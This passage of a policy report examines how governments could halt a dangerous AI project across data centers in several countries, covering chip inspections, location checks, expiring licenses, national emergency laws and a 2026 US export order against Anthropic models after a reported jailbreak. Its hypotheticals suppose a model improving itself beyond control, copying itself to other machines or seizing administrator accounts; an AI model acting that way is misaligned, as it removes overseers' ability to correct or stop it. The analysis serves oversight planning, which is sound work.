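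Inspectors could verify a shutdown with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. For a shutdown, they could also check that the breakers are open and seal them. Access is an obstacle because a host government or company may not want foreigners walking around its most valuable computers. Travel would also cause delays when hours matter, unless the inspectors already worked at the site.

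Timing also affects what routine inspections can prove. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip smuggling, lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable safeguard. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that inspections should instead come at random or on very short notice, as nuclear inspections do.

### Controls built into chips

If governments could track or disable chips remotely, they would depend less on cooperation at each site. The three main proposals differ greatly in how close they are to use.

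**Location verification** is the closest. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Since signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometers away along the fiber, and measurements from several servers narrow the area. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that this kind of check, combined with physical inspections to follow up leads, is the most feasible approach. It also finds that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

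Congress may soon require something like this. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a safeguard on advanced chips sent abroad, which could be location checks or the periodic audits mentioned above. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a set of chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but none had become law.

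The industry objects to the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Yet Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, Foster says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. Trade associations also want proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can produce that proof without deploying the technology.

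The security objection seems harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would introduce weaknesses into the chips and the systems that depend on them. The designs also rely on secure areas inside processors, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in earlier versions of such areas.

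Even a reliable location system would be of limited use in a shutdown. Governments could use it beforehand to find out which countries have the chips and therefore must take part. During the shutdown, a response from a chip would prove that it is still on, but a missing response would be weaker evidence that it is off, because a running chip without a network connection can't respond either.

**Expiring licenses** would go further by making chips stop by default. A chip would work normally only while it held a valid digital license, which a regulator would renew periodically. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that scatters thousands of small locks across a chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. In another design, from the research organization RAND, an unlicensed chip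 drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that level, a site as large as DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia would still do the work of about 5,800 H100s.

How quickly this would work depends on how long a license lasts. If renewals are spread evenly over time and a regulator stops issuing them, the share of chips that have stopped after time t is

share stopped = t / T

where T is the length of a license and t is no longer than T. With 30-day licenses, only a tenth of the chips stop in the first three days. With one-day licenses they all stop within a day, but a day's fault at the licensing service would also stop every lawful user. Licenses that suit an emergency measured in hours would therefore demand an extremely dependable renewal service.

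**Remote disabling** would let an authority switch off particular chips without waiting for a license to run out. Ansari considers the main objection political, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign power could turn off. Designers have suggested requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve a shutdown. That might reassure buyers, but those governments would then have to agree during the emergency, which would reintroduce the coordination delay.

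Neither licenses nor remote disabling exists in a form that governments could use in 2026. H100s have some of the necessary features, such as secure startup and counters that record how much work the chip has done, but engineers designed the counters for debugging and their readings can be tampered with. One estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. If chipmakers started now, the chips would be in wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one device, a secure processor added alongside existing chips, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" built on such mechanisms, but acknowledges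 that some are not ready to deploy.

Nvidia sells security hardware for a smaller problem than halting a data center. Its Sentry system can quarantine a misbehaving AI agent within milliseconds, but Lacsina, in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, describes it as a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

### The technical requirements for a wider halt

Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures for a worldwide halt, in six groups: locating chips, controlling chip factories, monitoring how people use compute, monitoring developers in other ways, preventing the spread of models, and restricting research. They rate the technological readiness of 15 measures as high, meaning that no technical hurdle stands in the way; 12 as medium, meaning that real-world use needs significant effort; and eight as low, meaning that not even a working prototype exists.

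Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, monitoring them continuously and imposing controls at the site all rate high, and these measures matter most for closing a known site. Chips that enforce rules by themselves and location tracking built into hardware rate low. The ratings date from July 2025, and the one for location tracking now looks somewhat low, since Ansari considers software-based versions achievable in the near term. The ratings also cover only technology, not whether any government would let inspectors in.

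Governments don't need to control chip factories or ban lines of research to close one project, although they might want to do both afterwards. In one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues discuss, leaders act only after serious harm has occurred. They deal with the emergency first and then set up worldwide monitoring of compute.

Barnett and colleagues write that in an emergency, authorities would need to find out which machines a dangerous system is running on, and cloud and financial companies would need to check who their customers are so that the system can't acquire more resources. Power grids and stock markets would also need fail-safes against cascading failures. They consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down a system confined to data centers. They are unsure that any method would work on a system that has spread to ordinary computers, and the last resorts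 they suggest studying include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

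## Legal powers to shut down data centers in the host countries

Officials need a law that allows them to cut power to a data center against its owner's wishes, and hardly any country has written one with AI in mind. Most governments would have to stretch laws meant for wars, power shortages or cyberattacks. The newer AI laws mainly let governments take a model off the market, which ends sales but leaves the machines on.

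One way to compare these laws is to ask whether each would let a host government shut down the machines in the following hypothetical case. A developer rents a data center hall in the country and runs a new model there, which only its own researchers use. The company has never sold the model in that country. The model has not yet damaged anything, but the government has good evidence that it is improving itself and will soon be beyond anyone's control.

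### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission authority over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make binding any promises the company offers. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to answer before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

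In the hypothetical case, the developer could reply that it has put nothing on the European market. The Act exempts research and development on a model before its release. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the preamble, also exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to any product and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the Commission could argue that those duties apply. Even if the Commission won, Article 93 would not let an official enter a building or cut its power.

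In 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. Within about a day, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy, but the model kept running for users elsewhere.

Shutting down data centers is up to the EU member states, because the AI Act leaves national security to them. They have some strong laws, though not always suitable ones. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. The order barred the company from moving assets or making other major changes for a year without permission, but the minister suspended it in November. A government can therefore use an old, broadly worded law against a foreign-owned technology company without a new vote in parliament. However, this law is meant to keep essential goods available, which makes it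 a poor basis for shutting down a data center.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers data centers directly, and the national authorities that enforce it can give operators binding instructions. These instructions can only require operators to fix breaches of their cybersecurity duties, and a dangerous project with excellent security might not involve any.

### The United States

The United States has most of the chips, so its powers over its own territory matter most. The US government can also act against the company, for example through export controls, but the laws below concern data centers in the United States.

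The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put orders needed for national defense ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes this allocation authority as an extraordinary tool that might be more appropriate in an emergency. A president could try to take a data center's chips away from the dangerous project by assigning them to government work. Leaving the chips idle would be harder to justify under a law about production. An analysis in Lawfare notes that Congress designed the Act's main powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories, and that they fit AI awkwardly.

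The Biden administration used the Act to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, in an order since rescinded. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop limits on how customers could use its Claude models, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). In April, President Trump invoked it to support funding for oil, gas, coal and grid projects, according to Northey and Marshall's *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid* (2026). Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Act does not typically allow the government to seize companies and that companies can challenge its use in court.

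The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. According to Lawfare, the latest extension ends in September 2026, so an order issued now would depend on a later renewal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill with bipartisan sponsors, would renew the Act.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is faster, but it is meant for supplying electricity rather than cutting it off. When the Energy Secretary finds an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity, the Secretary can order companies, without notice or a hearing, to generate, deliver or transmit power. The section does not mention disconnecting a customer. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used it to let grid operators move data centers onto their backup generators, which freed up power for other customers and left the computers running.

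Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest US law comes to a power to shut down data centers. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president may close any "facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. In a lesser national emergency, the president may close radio stations but not wired facilities. Government lawyers would have to persuade a court that a data center is such a facility and that a runaway AI project amounts to a threat of war. If the court let the government close only the cables, the chips in the data center could keep running.

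If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, these arguments would be unnecessary. Whether the Act would cover the model in the hypothetical case depends on how the final text treats systems that a developer never releases. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but it gives the state no power to stop that use.

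A shutdown order might stay in force long enough to work even if courts later found it unlawful. On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most US steel mills to prevent a strike, without relying on any statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. A judge today could freeze a shutdown order within days, but officials might already have secured the weights by then.

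### The United Kingdom

The UK government has acknowledged that it currently has no power to direct organizations to act against a serious cyber threat. Its fallback is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which provides for emergency regulations. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including authorize the confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the monarch would cause serious delay.

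Ministers can make emergency regulations under the Act only when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to security. The event must be happening or about to happen, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with it. The regulations must be proportionate, and courts can strike them down. They lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them, and they last 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones. In the Act's first two decades no government used it to make emergency regulations, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

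The Act's powers depend on the threat, so the lack of sales in Britain would not prevent ministers from using them in the hypothetical case. Ministers would have to show that loss of life or disruption to services such as energy or communications was imminent. Evidence that a model might escape control in a few months would probably not be enough.

A bill now in Parliament would create a narrower power for more routine use. Part 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) would allow a minister to give directions to regulated companies when threats to network and information systems endanger national security. The directions could require a company to change how it manages its systems, or to remove or modify goods and services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026). The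 minister could skip consultation and withhold reasons on national security grounds, and a direction would override conflicting duties in other laws.

It is less clear that a direction could close a whole site. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) records that the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed adding an express power to make companies "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities". Without an express power, an operator could dispute an order to switch everything off, and could also dispute whether a model that has attacked nobody is a threat to network and information systems. A model preparing to copy itself onto other people's machines probably would be a threat, but one that was only becoming more capable might not be.

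The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords will take up the bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The government's proposed schedule for putting the bill into effect runs into 2029, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel with cross-party support, would have let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or the AI systems in them during AI emergencies. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed a site themselves, its operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Operators would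 also have had to install shutdown equipment, set up secure channels to the minister, hold regular exercises and complete a review before restarting.

The amendment would still not have covered the hypothetical case. It applied only to an AI system that had already helped cause a "compromise" of a computer network, which this model has not done. The system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and only the developer's researchers use this model. The drafters had listed "superintelligent AI" that escapes human oversight among the dangers for ministers to report on, but their definition excluded systems used only inside the company that develops them, where such an AI would probably first appear.

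In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords and called them a "vital safety net" (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government rejected the idea within days. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that a British switch would do little against superintelligence built in the United States.

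A British power to shut down data centers would achieve little if Britain used it alone. All of the country's data centers together, including those not used for AI, have a capacity of about two gigawatts, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), which is roughly what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. But in a coordinated shutdown Britain would only have to stop the British sites, and it would need a legal power to do that. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came close to this reasoning in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, when he said that no single country could address these challenges and promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

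The government did then propose a clause that month that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, have their models tested and penalize those that refuse, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A developer could come under these rules if an energy company or data center used its model, so it is again unclear whether they would cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Other changes would limit international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That group includes Norway and the United States but not the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, so Britain would need another legal route to give those three countries information gathered under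 the bill.

### Norway

Norway has the law that best fits the hypothetical case. Section 2-5 of its Security Act allows the King in Council, in practice the cabinet, to make any decision necessary to stop a planned or ongoing activity that could pose a "not insignificant" risk to national security interests. The cabinet can do so even if another law permits the activity, and it does not have to show that anyone has sold a model, attacked a network or broken a rule.

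The government used this section in March 2021 to stop Rolls-Royce from selling Bergen Engines, a Norwegian manufacturer, to a Russian-controlled company. It announced the decision about two weeks after pausing the sale. The cabinet could meet much sooner in an emergency, but it would need evidence of what was happening inside the data center. At Øvrebø, where nobody has publicly confirmed that OpenAI is a user, gathering that evidence might take longer than drafting the order. Norway has required data center operators to register with its communications authority since 2025, so officials could at least identify the operator and ask it for information.

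### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE appears to have published a law for halting an AI data center, but their rulers have broad powers. Article 62 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of Governance lets the king take urgent measures against an imminent danger to the kingdom, its people's security and interests, or the work of the state. The UAE's constitution allows martial law by decree. Both countries promise compensation when the state takes private property, but their courts do little to check acts that the government treats as matters of sovereignty.

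In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, officials' personal ties to the companies may matter more than the written law. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi prime minister, chairs Humain. Either man could probably have a site switched off with a phone call. These ties also give both governments a financial reason to hesitate, and foreign governments could not use a local court to make them act.

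### The powers compared

The times below are rough estimates of how long a government would take to go from its decision to a signed order if officials already had the evidence and a draft.

| Power | Who decides | Finding required | Notice and review | Compensation | Time to an order | Could it stop the machines in the hypothetical case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Breach of duties, or a serious risk after an evaluation | Optional dialogue first; EU courts | None stated | Weeks or months | No; it concerns the market |
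| US: Defense Production Act | President | Need for national defense | Little or no notice if urgent; federal courts | Possible constitutional claim | Days | Arguably, by reassigning the chips |
| US: Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy Secretary | Electricity emergency | No notice needed; federal courts | Regulators set terms if the parties cannot agree | Hours | Unlikely |
| US: Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or threat of war | Public proclamation; federal courts | For government use; none stated for closure | Hours | Arguably |
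| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Imminent serious damage; other laws inadequate | No notice needed; Parliament and the courts | Regulations may grant or refuse it | Hours or days | Yes, if the danger is close enough |
| UK: cyber bill (not yet law) | A minister | Cyber threat to national security | Minister can skip consultation; courts | Unclear | Days | Arguably |
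| Norway: Security Act, section 2-5 | Cabinet | "Not insignificant" risk to national security interests | Notice where time allows; courts | Full, if the state takes property | Hours or days | Yes |
| UAE: decree or executive order | Rulers | No published test for AI | Little | Promised if the state takes property | Hours, if the rulers agree | Yes, in practice |
| Saudi Arabia: Basic Law, Article 62 | King | Imminent danger | Little | Promised if the state takes property | Hours, if the king agrees | Yes, unless the site is a data embassy |

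### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, where a foreign country's law applies instead of the host's. Estonia has one in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. It keeps copies of important government records there, and Luxembourg treats the premises as inviolable, much like those of an ordinary embassy. Bahrain extended a version of the idea to private customers in 2018, with a law that makes data stored by foreign customers in Bahraini data centers subject to the law of the customer's own country.

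Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025, would go further. It describes three arrangements:

- In a **private hub**, a foreign government uses a data center for its own purposes and enjoys privileges and immunities there.
- In an **extended hub**, a company operates a data center under a foreign country's law, with that country's agreement.
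- In a **virtual hub**, a foreign country's law and courts govern the customers' data, while the data center is otherwise an ordinary Saudi business.

A frontier project could most plausibly use an extended or a virtual hub. In a virtual hub, Saudi officials would probably keep their power over the building and its electricity, but the foreign country's courts would decide who may copy, inspect or delete the weights. In an extended hub, the operator could argue that only the foreign government may order it to stop.

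Saudi Arabia would still control the grid, the fuel supply and the roads around the site, so it could stop the machines by force whatever the agreement said. Doing so would break a promise meant to attract foreign investors, so it might delay. If the foreign country is the developer's home state, the arrangement could make a shutdown simpler, because a US order would have legal force at a site in Saudi Arabia. If it is a third country, one more government has to agree before anyone can lawfully switch off the chips.

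## Whether the home government could stop the project alone

Host governments' laws would matter much less if the developer's home government could stop the whole project with one order. Under Premise 3 it could not, because no single state can reach all of the compute. Critics of the premise have a good case when the developer is American, and since June 2026 they have had an example to cite.

### The case for one order to headquarters

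A frontier developer's engineers start and stop jobs at its foreign sites over a network, using administrator accounts that work the same way whether the chips are in Ohio or Norway. The home government can shut down those sites without the host's police if it can make the engineers send the commands. To pressure the company, it can impose fines, search offices and prosecute executives.

The US government also controls much of what a foreign site needs. Under export control law, it can require a license to ship advanced AI chips abroad, and it has now applied the same law to AI models.

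Sometimes the home government only has to ask the company. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm's access to a model at the government's request (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

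### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

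Officials spent hours early the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. They were still available when a formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., the time given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers had lost access by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the ultimatum and less than five hours after the letter.

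The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign destination or any foreign person anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign persons included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

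Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the Commerce Department had often used them to restrict chip sales to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that military intelligence services in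 countries such as China and Russia might obtain.

One department could therefore act without waiting for the rest of the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of the House had already asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

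It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a foreigner inside the United States receives an "export" only when someone releases the underlying technology to them. A customer who sends a prompt sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. The government could respond that a rival can train an imitation on a huge number of answers, but the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on June 23.

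An order against moving the weights would be easier to defend. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself". Such an order would also be more useful in an emergency, when officials would worry less about foreign customers than about a copy of the model reaching a foreign data center. But they would have to write another individual letter, because the general control on weights no longer exists. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the Bureau formally removed the Biden administration's category for weights in November 2026.

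### Disputed evidence and the models' return

Anthropic said that on the day of the order the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In later tests, the company found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

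David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler said that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can check Anthropic's account but not the department's. The order took effect within hours, before the argument over the evidence.

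Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate, and it made more. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he also exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

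The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and compute for joint research, and work toward a common industry standard. It is not public whether Lutnick made these promises a formal condition of lifting the controls.

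### What stopped and what kept running

The order ended customers' access to two models. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and nobody had to close a data center or switch off a chip. The license requirement covered moving a model out of the United States, between foreign countries or within one, but nobody had to delete any weights, including any copy already abroad.

American employees could also keep using both models in the United States without a license. Anthropic's engineers almost certainly kept running Fable 5 during the ban, since they were testing a new filter for it. If a model were improving itself inside the company, a letter like Lutnick's would lock out foreign researchers but let American ones continue. To stop the work, the government would need to use one of its powers over domestic data centers.

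Customers who used Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also lost access, since Anthropic said when the controls ended that it would restore the model there. If any of those clouds had been running the model in Europe or Asia, the American order ended that service without any action by a host government. But all three companies are American, so the episode does not show whether a foreign operator would have cooperated.

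This weakens Premise 3. One government acting alone ended public use of a frontier model worldwide in a single evening, and it could probably make a cooperative company stop its internal work abroad just as quickly. Premise 1 still stands because the order did not move any chips. Premise 2 also stands because the chips stayed on and Anthropic kept control of them and the weights. The order showed that a home government can command a company, but not how much a project could still do on foreign chips if that command failed.

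### A company that refuses

Anthropic was an easy company for the government to command because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, its leaders were in the United States, and it had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Yet Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The company complied only when it faced a formal order with penalties.

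Anthropic fought another order in court. Earlier in 2026, the administration had designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in late August and found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record supporting its actions as "slim". But in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Such lawsuits would prevent a shutdown only if a judge suspended the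 order before the company obeyed it.

Open defiance by the company would be harder to handle. Police could close the American sites and arrest executives, but foreign sites would keep running as long as someone abroad had the passwords. If officers raided the headquarters and cut its network before the engineers had ended the jobs abroad, the government would lose the easiest way to end those jobs. If the AI system had taken over the administrator accounts, the company might be unable to obey even if it wanted to.

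### A site that a foreign company owns

The developer can usually stop its own jobs on rented chips without help from the chips' owner. A foreign owner becomes an obstacle if it has a copy of the weights, or if the developer has lost control and somebody must cut the power. The US government would then have to pressure a company outside its territory through the supply of chips or money.

Its chip controls still apply after the chips are sold. A rule the Bureau issued in November 2026 requires anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country to get a license if they know it will go to a data center that provides a lot of compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also applies if someone later puts the chips to such a use, even if whoever has them then took no part in the original sale. American chips are still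 covered when they are built into a foreign machine.

The threshold is low. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and 12 million units equal only about 760 H100s. The rule is aimed at Chinese customers and would not apply to an American developer's site in Abu Dhabi, but the department could try to impose similar terms on one named project.

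These controls work slowly. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". They would lose later deliveries, but the chips they already have would keep running, since nobody can yet disable them remotely. An owner that depends on new American chips every year, as G42 would in Abu Dhabi, has a strong reason to cooperate, but it would still have to decide to do so, probably after consulting its own government.

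Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions law, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block foreign-exchange transactions and dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury could freeze the owner's American assets and forbid American banks, chipmakers and cloud companies to deal with it. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

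The Berman Amendment prevents the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials". A model's answers may qualify, which is one reason *Harvard Law Review* considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for the June order than export law. The amendment would be less of an obstacle to freezing a bank account or stopping deliveries of spare parts. But sanctions only make a site more expensive to run. An owner that does little business in dollars, or whose government is willing to cover its losses, could keep the site running for longer than an emergency would last.

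### A host that forbids compliance

A host government might order people at the site to keep the machines running. Engineers at headquarters could still shut them down remotely, and might finish before the host found out. If the host acted first, it could have the local operator cut the outside connections, which would leave the chips and the weights under its control. The US government could then do little beyond threatening sanctions, and would need the host's agreement to shut down the site.

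Some governments have laws against obeying certain American orders. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with listed US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The list does not include export controls on AI, and European officials did not stop Anthropic from carrying out the June order, though they were unhappy with it. A government that wanted to keep a site running would more likely use emergency powers than a blocking statute. Local staff could then face prosecution at home for obeying the US order and American penalties for ignoring it.

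### A home government that does not want to act

All of this assumes the US government wants the project stopped. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the June order surprised lawyers partly because the administration had until then promoted a "hands off" approach to export restrictions on AI models. Officials could refuse to act because they doubt the evidence, fear falling behind China or want the system for themselves. They might also compromise, as when American agencies and companies regained access to Mythos 5 while most foreign users remained cut off.

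If the home state refused to act, the host states could not stop the project on their own. They could close the sites in their territory, but most of the compute of the leading American developers appears to be in the United States, where only American authorities can enter a building or cut its power. Any coalition to stop one of these projects would therefore need the United States. Whether the United States would also need partners depends on whether the company obeys and who controls the foreign sites. Other governments had no formal say in when the June order began, whom it covered or when it ended, so a host state that saw a danger before American officials did would have to persuade them or settle for closing the sites in its territory.

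## What happens if one country acts before the others

Suppose the United States closes a project's American sites on a Monday, one host government follows on Tuesday and another on Thursday. Under Premise 2, the machines still running until Thursday are enough to continue the dangerous activity. Under Premise 4, the first closure also helps the project by warning it of the others. Either premise could be false even if the other is true. The remaining machines may be too few to continue the activity, or the project may have no use for the warning.

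### Counting the work that continues

Let time run from the first possible halt, the moment when the first government could stop its own sites. Country i holds a share sᵢ of the project's compute and halts it dᵢ hours later. Residual compute at time t is the combined share of the countries that have not yet acted:

R(t) = sum of sᵢ over every country with dᵢ > t

If the first government can act as soon as it decides to, the coordination delay is the largest dᵢ among the necessary countries. The work done after the first possible halt is

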